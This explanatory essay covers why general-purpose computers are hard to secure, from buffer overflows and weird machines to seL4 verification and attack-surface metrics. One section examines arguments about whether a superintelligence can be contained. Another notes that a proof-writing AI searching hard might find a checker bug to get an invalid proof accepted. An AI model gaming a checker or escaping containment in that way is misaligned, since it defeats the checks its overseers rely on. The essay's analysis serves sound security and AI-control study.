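# Why general-purpose computers are hard to secure, and how far isolation protects them

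## What a general-purpose computer is and what securing one means

A general-purpose computer is a machine that can run any program loaded into it, within the limits of its memory and the time available. Examples include laptops, phones, web servers and the computers inside many cars and cash registers. Computer security is the work of making such a machine enforce rules about who may read, change or run what. It differs from reliability because the rules must hold even when someone is trying to get around them. A bug triggered by one input in a billion rarely affects ordinary users, but an attacker who learns of it can supply that input every time.

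A simple pocket calculator has almost none of this trouble because it does only the few things its maker chose. The maker fixes the arithmetic in the circuits, and the keys enter only digits and operations. Pressing them in a strange order may give a wrong answer or an error, but no sequence of keys will make the calculator store letters or send mail.

Most general-purpose computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and store both as numbers. The processor holds the address of the next instruction, fetches the number stored there, carries it out and moves on. The number itself doesn't show whether it is meant as an instruction or as, say, a letter in somebody's name. Modern processors let software mark parts of memory as data only, which helps if the software sets the marks correctly. Keeping programs in memory as numbers makes the machine useful for many jobs, because installing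 a program just means writing numbers into memory. One machine can do the payroll in the morning and a weather forecast in the afternoon. The same arrangement makes the machine vulnerable, because anyone who can get the right numbers into memory and direct the processor to them can reprogram it without the owner's permission.

*Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the report of a Pentagon task force chaired by Willis Ware, ranks computer systems by how much of this freedom they give the user. At the lowest level, users can only pick from ready-made queries. At the second, they write commands that an intermediary program carries out directly. At the third, they write programs, but only in the languages the machine's compiler accepts (a compiler translates programs into instructions for the processor). At the highest, they can write anything, including new compilers. According to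 the report, systems become harder to secure as users get more of this freedom.

Restricting what users can do gives only limited protection. James Anderson warned in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a research plan for the US Air Force, that even a user without full programming powers might reach forbidden data if the designers had made a mistake. Anderson's second volume mentions nonsense parameters and unexpected interruptions as ways to look for such mistakes.

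### Who enforces the rules

A computer shared by several people or programs needs a way to keep them out of each other's work. The kernel, the core of the operating system, does most of this job. It controls memory, files and devices on behalf of all other software. When a word processor saves a letter, for example, it calls the kernel, which finds space on the disk and writes the letter there.

Privilege is permission to do things that others may not. A school's administrator can install software on the classroom computers, but a pupil cannot. The processor supports this distinction in hardware. In its privileged mode, which engineers in the 1970s called the supervisor state, code can use every instruction and access all of memory. In the ordinary mode, the processor blocks instructions that would drive devices directly or change the limits on memory. An attacker with an ordinary account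 therefore usually wants to run code in the privileged mode, where these limits don't apply.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the rules to hold. Suppose two people share a computer and one of them keeps private letters on it. The processor, the kernel and the program that checks passwords must all work correctly. The other person's chess game can have many bugs without exposing the letters, provided the kernel works. The base tends to be larger than it looks. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), a study of the Multics time-sharing operating system, Paul Karger and Roger Schell described a trap door (a hidden way past the checks) that an attacker plants in the compiler. Rebuilding the operating system from clean source code does not remove the trap door, because the compiler puts it back each time. The compiler therefore belongs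 to the base too, even though it may not be running when the letters are at risk.

Anderson's study also set out the idea of a reference monitor, a single checker that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. In a hospital, every request to open a patient's record would go through it. The list is like a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might want to use, and an entry such as "read" or "write" where they meet. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the checker, that no request bypass it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The size requirement has proved hard to meet, since the software that enforces the rules in a real operating system tends to grow along with the rest of the system.

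### A name that is too long

A toy program that greets visitors shows how the rules fail. It reserves 16 bytes of memory for the visitor's name, at one letter per byte. The next 8 bytes hold the address of the instruction the processor should jump to after the greeting. The programmer assumed that names are short and wrote a loop that copies letters into memory until the input ends, without checking the length.

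```
                16 bytes for the name             8 bytes: where to go next
Before input  | . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . | address of the next step |
12 letters in | A d a   L o v e l a c e . . . . | address of the next step |
24 letters in | M a x i m i l i a n a   F e a t | h e r s t o n e          |
```

Counting the space between the names, Ada Lovelace fits, but Maximiliana Featherstone does not, and the last eight letters of her name overwrite the address. When the greeting finishes, the processor looks up where to go next, finds the numbers 104, 101, 114 and so on, which are the codes for h, e, r and the letters that follow, and treats them as an address. Almost certainly no usable memory lies there, so the kernel stops the program, and people notice only a crash.

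But the visitor chose those eight bytes. Someone who deliberately sends 24 bytes ending in a meaningful address decides what the processor does next, even though the programmer wrote the routine to accept only a name.

The rest of the basic vocabulary fits onto this case. The missing length test is a vulnerability, a mistake in design, code or configuration that lets someone break the system's security rules. A 24-byte name built to take advantage of it is an exploit. A patch is a correction to faulty software, here one added line that rejects any name over 16 bytes. And if the person who discovers the missing test tells nobody, the flaw is a zero-day: a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, who have had zero days to prepare. (People use the same word for an exploit of such a flaw.)

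A reported flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. Jerome Saltzer (1974) sent colleagues at MIT and elsewhere *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered problems that people had reported and a colleague had checked, but that nobody had yet fixed on MIT's own machine.

### Exploits as programs for an unintended machine

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), the security researcher Thomas Dullien explained why failures like the greeting program's overflow are so hard to rule out. He argued that the programmer has a small special-purpose machine in mind. The greeting machine waits for a name, holds a name of up to 16 letters, prints a greeting and waits again. Instead of building that machine, the programmer writes software that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. The imitation can go wrong because the real computer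 can get into vastly more states than the imagined one.

The 24 bytes in the toy case hold 192 bits, so they can take 2^192 different patterns. If only one value of the 64-bit address is correct, at most 2^128 of those patterns have a meaning in the programmer's design. Meaningless patterns therefore outnumber meaningful ones by at least 18 billion billion to one.

Dullien sorts the states of the real computer into those that match a state of the imagined machine, those that occur briefly between such states, and all the rest, which he calls weird states. A vulnerability is a way to get into a weird state. The software keeps running once it is there. Its instructions, which assume a proper state, operate on contents that make no sense, and each new input triggers more of them. Whoever sends the inputs is then choosing operations one after another, as a programmer does. Dullien calls the resulting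 device a weird machine. An exploit is a program for it that ends by breaking a security rule. The designer did not know the machine existed and it is undocumented, so the attacker has to work out what each input does by experiment and close reading.

On this account, overwriting the address is mainly a convenience for the attacker. Weird machines are awkward to program, and controlling the address lets the attacker switch to programming the processor itself, whose behaviour is well documented. Dullien's example shows that an attacker can manage without it. He describes a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who sends a stored password gets the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The security rule is that nobody should do better than guessing. With 2^32 possible passwords, a thousand guesses should have at most about a 1 in 4.3 million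 chance of success.

Dullien wrote two versions of this server, one with 45 lines and one with 66, and assumed an attacker who can pause the program at any moment and flip one bit of its memory outside a few protected cells. The longer version keeps its pairs in a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next. By changing one of those addresses by one, the attacker makes the program read an entry starting one cell off, so that it treats a secret as a password and the defender's password as an address. The attacker can then send a request that makes the program, during its normal cleanup, overwrite the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the secret. Throughout the attack, the processor runs only the server's own instructions, in an order the programmer allowed.

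The shorter version keeps its pairs in a plain row of cells and searches them from the start every time. Here the flipped bit gains the attacker nothing significant. Dullien argues that an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same result with at most 10,000 extra exchanges. So the same attacker can exploit one implementation of the intended machine but not the other. The result covers a very small program and a single flipped bit, and Dullien calls such statements "supremely difficult" for complex systems. He adds that experts have repeatedly declared flaws harmless that someone later exploited.

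The phrase "weird machine" is older than his paper. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces it to an earlier talk that described exploitation as finding a machine inside the target and programming it with crafted inputs. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the idea shifted the root cause of exploits from the programmer's error to the target system as a whole. That seems half right for the greeting program. The missing length test is a programmer's error, and one line would fix it. But how much an attacker can do after the error depends on the rest of the program, nearly all of which may be correct.

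Calling a state weird requires knowing what machine the programmer intended, but Dullien concedes that programmers often work from a specification that is badly incomplete or does not exist. In such cases, whether a behaviour is a flaw isn't settled until it harms someone.

### What the first studies found

People began to worry about exploits in the late 1960s, when organisations started sharing one large computer among many people at distant terminals. Until then, Ware observed, the basic way to protect a computer had been to isolate the whole system somewhere outsiders could not easily enter. Terminals spread across the country made that impossible. His task force's covering memorandum to the Defense Science Board concluded that the technology of 1970 could protect a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and every terminal and line was protected, but not an open one,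 in which people without clearance worked at unprotected terminals. It also concluded that software safeguards alone would not be enough for either kind of system, partly because operating systems had become too large to test under every condition that might arise. The Pentagon kept the task force's report confidential until 1975.

Anderson's panel thought the report listed criteria that a secure system had to meet without saying which would suffice, and that it might even have done harm. The panel focused instead on the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes hostile programs. Locked doors and encrypted lines don't stop such a user, who already has access. The panel proposed the reference monitor as its answer, and the machines of the day fell far short of that standard. GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions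 with its supporting software, far too many to check, and most of it ran in the supervisor state with the limits on memory switched off.

An appendix to Anderson's second volume describes a successful attack on one of these Honeywell machines. When looking up a file name, the system used some of the user's memory as scratch space and read part of its catalogue into it. If the name did not exist, the system returned an error but did not clear the scratch space, which still held other people's user names and passwords. To carry out the attack, the testers placed machine instructions in an array, where a program normally keeps numbers, and had the processor run them. Attackers could therefore already exploit the confusion of data with instructions in 1972.

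Anderson reported that every known "tiger team", a group hired to break into a system as a test, had succeeded. He cautioned that a team's failure would prove little, because the team might have missed a flaw, and that fixing the flaws a team found would not show whether others remained. He also thought there was little chance of securing a system later if its designers had not planned for security from the start.

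Multics was the best available test of that last opinion, because its designers had planned for it. The Air Force was considering the system for a centre where people cleared for Secret and people cleared for Top Secret would share a machine. Karger and Schell examined it between March 1972 and June 1973, attacking it on two generations of hardware, with only preliminary results for the newer one. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) wrote that they had found significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than both its contemporaries and the systems of 2002. They considered the individual flaws much less important than the demonstration that malicious software, such as a trap door, could subvert the protections altogether. They also reported that Multics had few overflows like the one in the greeting program, because its developers wrote most of it in PL/I, a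 language in which a programmer would have to "work very hard" to produce one. Most of the later systems that suffered many overflow attacks were written in C, which makes such errors very easy to produce.

By then people at MIT were trying to turn such experience into rules for designers. Saltzer (1974) set out five principles drawn from Multics, along with the weaknesses he knew it still had. A year later he and Michael Schroeder lengthened the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and textbooks still teach that version. The protection mechanism should be small and simple. It should check every access and refuse it unless there is a reason to grant it. Its security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Where possible, a dangerous act should require two separate keys. Each program and each user should have only the privileges the job needs.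 Users should share as little machinery as possible, because whatever they share can carry information or damage between them. The protection should also be easy enough to use that people will apply it correctly without thinking.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than laws. None of them would have caught the missing length test, but they limit the consequences of such a mistake. If the greeting program has no privileges beyond printing a greeting, an attacker who takes it over gains very little.

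MIT also tried to rebuild Multics around a core small enough to audit. After several years of experiments, Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer concluded in *The Multics Kernel Design Project* that kernels whose correctness people can verify "may someday be feasible".

### Hardening and isolation

An owner can do broadly two things about the greeting program. One is to harden it, which means removing flaws, features and privileges or adding checks, so that an attacker has less to work with. The owner could add the length test, rewrite the program in a language that makes such tests automatically, strip its privileges, or delete features nobody uses. Hardening works to the extent that somebody finds the flaws or makes whole classes of them impossible.

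An owner can also secure a flawed program by isolating it, which means limiting which other systems it can affect or be affected by. The owner might run it on a simulated computer, called a virtual machine, or on a separate computer with no network connection. The flaw remains, but if the isolation holds, an attacker who exploits it cannot use the program to reach other systems. Isolation can also stop a program that the owner does not trust from reaching the outside world, which is usually called containment. Both uses depend on the boundary around the program. If that boundary is software, it also runs on a general-purpose computer and can have flaws of its own.

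Hardening and isolation overlap in practice, since a reference monitor is hardened software that isolates users from one another. Anderson's panel considered giving each user a virtual machine with a small security kernel underneath. The main drawback, according to the detailed plan, was that people might not be able to share data and programs as freely as their work required. Ware's task force had met the same difficulty with physical separation. Ware wrote that keeping two computers might be the cheapest way to protect secrets if an installation could do all its classified work on one and everything else on the other, but this would be inefficient for anyone who needed to use both.

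## What can be proved about a program's security

An owner who relies on a software boundary wants to know that it has no flaws. Testing cannot show this, because testers try only some of the possible inputs and an attacker can look for one they missed. A proof can cover every input, but there are limits to what anyone can prove about programs in general. Logicians found the first of these limits in the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic general-purpose computer.

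### Why no checker works on every program

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H outputs "stops", Contrary loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. H's output is therefore wrong when Contrary is run on its own text, so H cannot exist.

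In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result, now called Rice's theorem. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Behaviour is what a program does with its inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as the number of loops, which a checker can easily count.

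The proof shows that any such checker could solve the halting problem. If a checker could tell whether any given program prints the word SECRET on some input, we could use it to find out whether a program T stops on input I. We would write a new program that runs T on I, discards T's output, and then runs Leaker, a program that prints SECRET. The new program prints SECRET exactly when T stops on I, so the checker's answer would show whether T stops. Turing had proved that no program can work that out in every case, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for any property that a program running silently forever lacks. If such a program has the property, we can apply the argument to the opposite property.

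Strictly, the theorem applies to an idealised machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle run a program until it stops or repeats a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so this method is impractical.

### Viruses and access rights

Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied the same reasoning to computer viruses, programs that spread by infecting other programs. He imagined a detector D that correctly classifies every program as a virus or not. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on its own code and infects other programs only if D reports that P is not a virus. D is wrong about P either way, because P spreads if D clears it and does nothing harmful if D calls it a virus.

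The result still allows detectors that make only one kind of error. A detector that rejects every program able to write to other programs' files will catch P and all other viruses that spread that way, but it will also reject compilers and software installers. Designers of real detectors have to choose which errors to accept.

Cohen (1984) also listed the only three kinds of system with any potential for protection against viruses. The first kind shares nothing, and the second, which includes pocket calculators, cannot run general programs. The third limits both what people share and how far shared information can travel from one user to the next. Cohen thought only the third kind was of practical interest.

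Some years before, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had asked a similar question about the reference monitor's grid of users, files and rights. The grid changes over time according to rules. One rule might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it, and other rules create or delete users and files. *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) defined the safety problem as deciding whether a certain user can ever acquire a certain right to a certain object, given a starting grid and a set of rules. A school, for instance, would want to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could let a pupil read next week's exam. The three proved that no algorithm can decide this for every set of rules, because such rules can make the grid imitate any program, with a particular right appearing only if the imitated program stops.

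They also proved that restricted versions of the problem are decidable. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder that same year presented a specific protection system for which an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size.

Proofs that only people check can contain mistakes, and the 1976 paper did. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a faulty assumption in one proof and a step elsewhere that did not establish what it should have. They repaired both, and the main result stands. Although the 1976 paper was widely considered the foundation of its field, they knew of no earlier report of either error.

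These results rule out a method that works on every program or every set of rules, but not a proof about one particular program. The owner of the greeting program can show that it never writes past its 16 bytes, if it was written so that this is true and reasonably easy to see. The results therefore limit people most when they must judge programs that others wrote, especially hostile others. Cohen's P defeats the detector because its author knows the detector and builds P around it. People who write their own boundary, by contrast, can choose a design they can prove correct.

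### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used computability theory to argue that total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. Their argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output.
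2. To contain it, a control procedure must stop R from acting when R would harm humans and allow it to act otherwise. The procedure therefore needs a function, Harm(R, D), that gives the right verdict in every case.
3. No such function exists for arbitrary programs. Take any program T and input I, and write a program that runs T on I and then carries out an action that harms humans. It does harm if and only if T stops, so Harm would solve the halting problem.
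4. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex.
5. Deciding whether a superintelligence will do harm is therefore as hard as deciding it for arbitrary programs, and no algorithm can do it.

The third step is sound and is in effect a case of Rice's theorem. The weak point is the move from there to the fifth. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, objected that the engineers of an AI system would be working on one particular program, and that they could in principle build it so that it does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved.

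One can accept the fourth step and still dispute the conclusion. It may be possible to prove that no program on an ordinary operating system can alter a certain file, even though the system runs whatever programs its users give it and nobody can predict in general what those programs will do. Such a proof concerns the kernel, so it holds for any program running on top of it.

The second step also sets a strict requirement for containment. A procedure that never let R act would prevent every harm R could do by acting, but it would not count as containment because it would also block harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that total isolation is an option, but object that it would forfeit the benefits of having the machine. Their own proof relies on isolation, since it assumes that running T cannot hurt anyone because a Turing machine is cut off from the outside world.

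So the theorem rules out a perfect judge of which actions to let through, but it still allows a boundary that limits what any program inside can reach. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, because it works only on restricted classes of programs and inputs. That is a fair objection to verifying the superintelligence, whose input is the whole world, but a weaker one to verifying the box. CSER cautions, however, that a program that is predictable in principle can still be too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

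### How a proof about a program works

Formal verification needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program may do, and a proof that the code never does anything else. For the greeting program, part of the specification might be that reading a name changes no memory outside the 16 bytes reserved for it. The proof would use an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run, which here is that the program has copied at most 16 letters. The invariant holds at the start, when the count is zero. If the loop copies a letter only when the count is below 16, each pass leaves the count at 16 or less, so the invariant holds after every pass, for every possible name. The faulty version has no length test, so the proof fails where the flaw is, at the step from 16 letters to 17.

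The best-known program to go through this process in full is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that need the processor's privileged mode). Device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. A program on seL4 can act on an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and its permitted uses.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the seL4 kernel at three levels. The abstract specification states what each kernel operation must achieve, the executable specification states how, and the C code implements it. The paper proves that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable one allows. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs in formal logic, checked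 every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop, and has no overflow like the one in the greeting program.

Code that matches its specification can still share the specification's mistakes. Klein and colleagues accept this up to a point, so they also proved security properties of the specification. One is integrity, which means that no program can change data unless the access policy allows it. Another is authority confinement, which means that no program will ever gain more rights than the policy predicts. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that whether a program can gain such extra rights is undecidable in general, but the proof settles it for one kernel under suitable policies.

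Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and early work on a version for another processor had already found. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, which testing would be expected to catch, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### What it cost, and whether AI could make it cheaper

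Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, says the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written by hand for one type of processor). The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for each line of C covered. By 2014, with the security proofs and other extensions, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

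| Work on seL4, as Klein and colleagues counted it | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the code matches the specification | 20.5 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiled program against the C code | 2 |

Nine of the 20.5 person-years went into general tools and libraries that later projects can reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team repeating the exercise on a new kernel would need about 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. Even a small optimisation that took about a day to write typically took one person two or three days to verify.

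An AI system that writes proofs could reduce the work of proving a kernel correct. Nobody would have to trust the system, because the proof checker tests each step the same way whoever wrote it. Going by the seL4 figures, if the system did all the proof work on a new kernel, the total human effort would fall from about 8 person-years to a little over 2. It could also greatly reduce the work of keeping the proof up to date as the code changes, which may matter more over a kernel's lifetime.

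People would still have to decide what to prove. A proof checker accepts a correct proof that a program meets its specification, even if the specification is wrong or leaves out something the owner cares about. The checker is also software, so a system that searches very hard for anything the checker will accept might find an invalid proof that passes because of a bug. A small, well-tested checker makes this less likely.

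### What the proof takes for granted

According to Trustworthy Systems, faults can still occur where the seL4 proof relies on assumptions. The proof does not cover the hand-written assembly code or the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. It assumes that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly and that the hardware works as its makers describe, though Klein and colleagues note that lists of known errors are often among the longer sections of processor manuals. Attackers have since broken assumptions of this kind through processor side channels, which reveal data through effects such as timing. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing.

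The security theorems also hold only if the system is configured according to a suitable policy. A running system can contain tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability could give a program access it should not have. So the seL4 developers built a tool that generates the configuration from a diagram of the system's components, along with a proof that the two match.

The compiler was originally on the list of assumptions too, and Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had shown how that assumption can fail. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he described a C compiler that he had altered in two ways. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password known to Thompson. When it compiled a clean copy of the compiler's source code, it added both alterations to the result. He could then delete the alterations from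 the source code, and each new compiler would still carry them. Karger and Schell had described a similar trap door ten years earlier, and Thompson traced the idea to an Air Force report on Multics. Reading the source code of the password program or the compiler would not reveal the alterations, and a valid proof about that source code would not rule them out.

The seL4 team checked the compiler's output instead of trusting the compiler. One tool translates the compiled machine instructions into logic, and others prove that the instructions do what the C code specifies. If the compiler had inserted a trap door into one of the functions covered, that proof should fail. When the team compiled the kernel at a moderate level of optimisation, the check succeeded for all the functions in the original proof except those that deal directly with the hardware. At the higher level normally used for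 seL4, it succeeded for 79 per cent of functions in the latest attempt Klein and colleagues reported.

The checking tools were themselves compiled and run on computers, so some trust remains. But a corrupt compiler would now have to alter several unrelated tools in exactly the way that hides its own changes. David Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a different defence. The owner compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect copy bit by bit. Under the right conditions, a match means the suspect copy contains only what is in its source, unless the unrelated compiler has a matching trap door.

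### A helicopter with one part under attack

Most computers run far more software than anyone has verified. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested what a verified kernel does for the unverified software in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter and that vehicle experts then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

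In 2013 a red team, as tiger teams are now called, broke into the original helicopter. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), an account by the seL4 developers, the team could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere. The helicopter had a flight computer, which controlled its flight, and a mission computer, which handled the camera and communicated with the ground station. The mission computer ran all its software as one large program on Linux, so a flaw in the camera software could expose the rest.

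Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first put the whole program into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which by itself did not make it safer. Then they split it into parts that could communicate only through a few narrow channels. They rewrote the most important parts, including the one that checks whether a command really comes from the ground station, in a language that rules out memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine and assumed that attackers would get into it.

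The red team received all the code and documentation, and the developers gave it full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if it had already broken in, but it failed to reach the other parts of the system. In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft still operated safely, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. According to DARPA (2025), two test pilots were on board.

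These reports come from people who built or paid for the system, and a failed break-in proves little, as Anderson warned. In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited the public to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's designers, reported that the attacks failed. The proof and the trial together give more reason for confidence than the failed attacks alone. The proof shows that, if its assumptions hold, programs can affect one another only through the channels the policy allows, and the trial gave skilled attackers a chance to find a false assumption.

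The developers linked the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter by informal argument, not by proof. They assumed that the encryption was sound and excluded radio jamming. They expect the method to become less useful when security depends on many trusted components, or on very large ones. Work on the method continues, and Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that its team had finished a first integration of seL4 into aircraft mission software.

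A verified boundary also does not stop bad information from arriving through a permitted channel. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how the helicopter's camera can lock onto a spot on the ground and guide the aircraft into an orbit around it. An attacker who controls the camera's software cannot rewrite the flight software but can send it false positions. The mission software checks the data it receives from the camera, so safety then depends on how well those checks are written.

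## What an attack surface is and why it grows

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send data to it or get data from it. A program that only lets outsiders type a name and read a greeting has a small attack surface. If the owner also lets it read names from a file and answer requests over the internet, the attack surface grows, even if the new code contains no mistakes.

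The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *attack surface* in much the same way, as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. Others use the phrase more loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, found that professionals mean different things by it and that 71 per cent of papers neither defined it nor cited a definition. So a claim that a company's attack surface has doubled means little until we know what was counted.

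### How to measure it

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea of an attack surface as an alternative to counting bugs. Howard, Pincus and Wing pointed out in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* that a bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs and treats a trivial bug like a disastrous one. They instead counted opportunities for attack, using 20 features of Windows that attackers had often exploited, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts. The list came from expert knowledge of past attacks on Windows, which made the method hard to use on other systems.

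*A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) replaced the list with a general definition that divides the surface into methods, channels and data items. Methods are the routines in a program that receive data from outside or send it out. Channels are the connections an outsider uses to reach the program, such as network sockets. Data items are files and other stored data that both the program and an outsider can use, so that one can write something the other later reads.

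Each item's weight is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort needed to reach it. For a method, the potential damage depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs before using it. Adding up the weights separately for methods, channels and data items gives three totals.

Manadhata, Wing and colleagues applied this to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two programs that let people store and fetch files over a network, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*. They gave the value 5 to root, the Unix account that can do anything, 4 to a special account that ProFTPD uses, 3 to an ordinary logged-in user and 1 to a visitor without an account. A routine that runs as root and is open to any visitor has a weight of 5/1 = 5. If only root can reach the same routine, its weight is 5/5 = 1, because an attacker who can use it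 already has all the access it could provide. ProFTPD's total for methods works out as follows.

| Privileges of the routine | Who can reach it | Entry and exit points | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Root | 16 | 5/5 | 16.0 |
| Root | Logged-in users | 25 | 5/3 | 41.7 |
| Root | Anyone | 27 | 5/1 | 135.0 |
| ProFTPD's account | Logged-in users | 10 | 4/3 | 13.3 |
| ProFTPD's account | Anyone | 29 | 4/1 | 116.0 |
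| Total | | 107 | | 322.0 |

The printed total is 312.99, but the paper's working gives 321.9, so two digits have probably changed places. Wu-FTPD's score of 392.3 is higher than either total, so the error doesn't affect the comparison. Manadhata and colleagues later measured two mail servers the same way.

| | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD | Courier-IMAP | Cyrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 322.0 | 392.3 | 522.0 | 383.6 |
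| Channels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Data items | 18.9 | 17.6 | 72.1 | 66.5 |
| Lines of code | 28,000 | 26,000 | 33,000 | 34,000 |

ProFTPD has the smaller attack surface in methods, Wu-FTPD has a slightly smaller one in data items, and the two file servers tie on channels, so neither is smaller overall. Manadhata and colleagues leave the choice to the buyer. Someone worried that an attacker will gain higher privileges on the machine should choose ProFTPD, while someone mainly worried about the stored files should choose Wu-FTPD. Adding the three totals would hide this choice, and the larger numbers for methods would dominate the sum.

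The weights also affect the totals. Wu-FTPD has more data items than ProFTPD, 44 to 42, but its total is lower because fewer of them are open to everyone. The values behind the weights are judgements. If an ordinary login counted as 2 instead of 3 in assessing a file's accessibility, Wu-FTPD's total for data items would rise to 19.6 and ProFTPD would have the lower total. The difference on methods is much wider and would remain.

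Some evidence suggests that the measure tracks real risk. Manadhata and colleagues found more vulnerability reports for Wu-FTPD than for ProFTPD in each of three databases, with seven against three in one of them. This comparison covers only two programs and a handful of reports. In a broader check of 110 Microsoft security bulletins, the attributes behind the weights were related to Microsoft's severity ratings in the expected direction. The approach is still in use. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) bases a score from 0 to 1 on the same ratio of damage to effort.

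### Flaws, code size and severity

A program can have a large attack surface and few flaws. When the owner of the greeting program adds the missing length test, the program has no known flaws left, but its surface stays the same because strangers can still send it a name. If the owner instead disconnects the program from the internet, the surface shrinks and the flaw remains. Manadhata and colleagues deliberately assume that every method has an exploitable flaw, since one may be found later. They also prove that, for the same attacker and surroundings, enlarging a system's surface leaves every earlier potential attack available and may add others. The proof doesn't show how many of these attacks would succeed.

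Code size is also a poor guide to the attack surface. Courier-IMAP has slightly less code than Cyrus, but its attack surface total for methods is 36 per cent higher. A short program that accepts data from everyone can have a larger attack surface than a long one that mostly does internal calculation no outsider can reach.

A system with a larger attack surface can also suffer less harm from an attack. Manadhata and colleagues imagine one system with 1,000 entry points, each with a weight of 1, and another with a single entry point with a weight of 999. The first has the larger total, but most people would prefer it, because an attacker who gets through one of its entry points gains little. They argue that such extremes should not arise when the measure is used to compare similar programs. Extremes do arise in whole networks, where one machine may control all the others.

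### New features and old ones

New features often let outsiders reach code that they could not reach before. For example, when web browsers gained the ability to draw three-dimensional graphics, a stranger's web page could send commands to a phone's graphics software. The makers of that software then had to deal with hostile input because of a feature in someone else's program. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, describes two flaws that attackers could reach through graphics commands. Each was in the graphics software for a different family of phone chips, and each helped attackers get past the sandbox, the boundary that Chrome puts around web pages.

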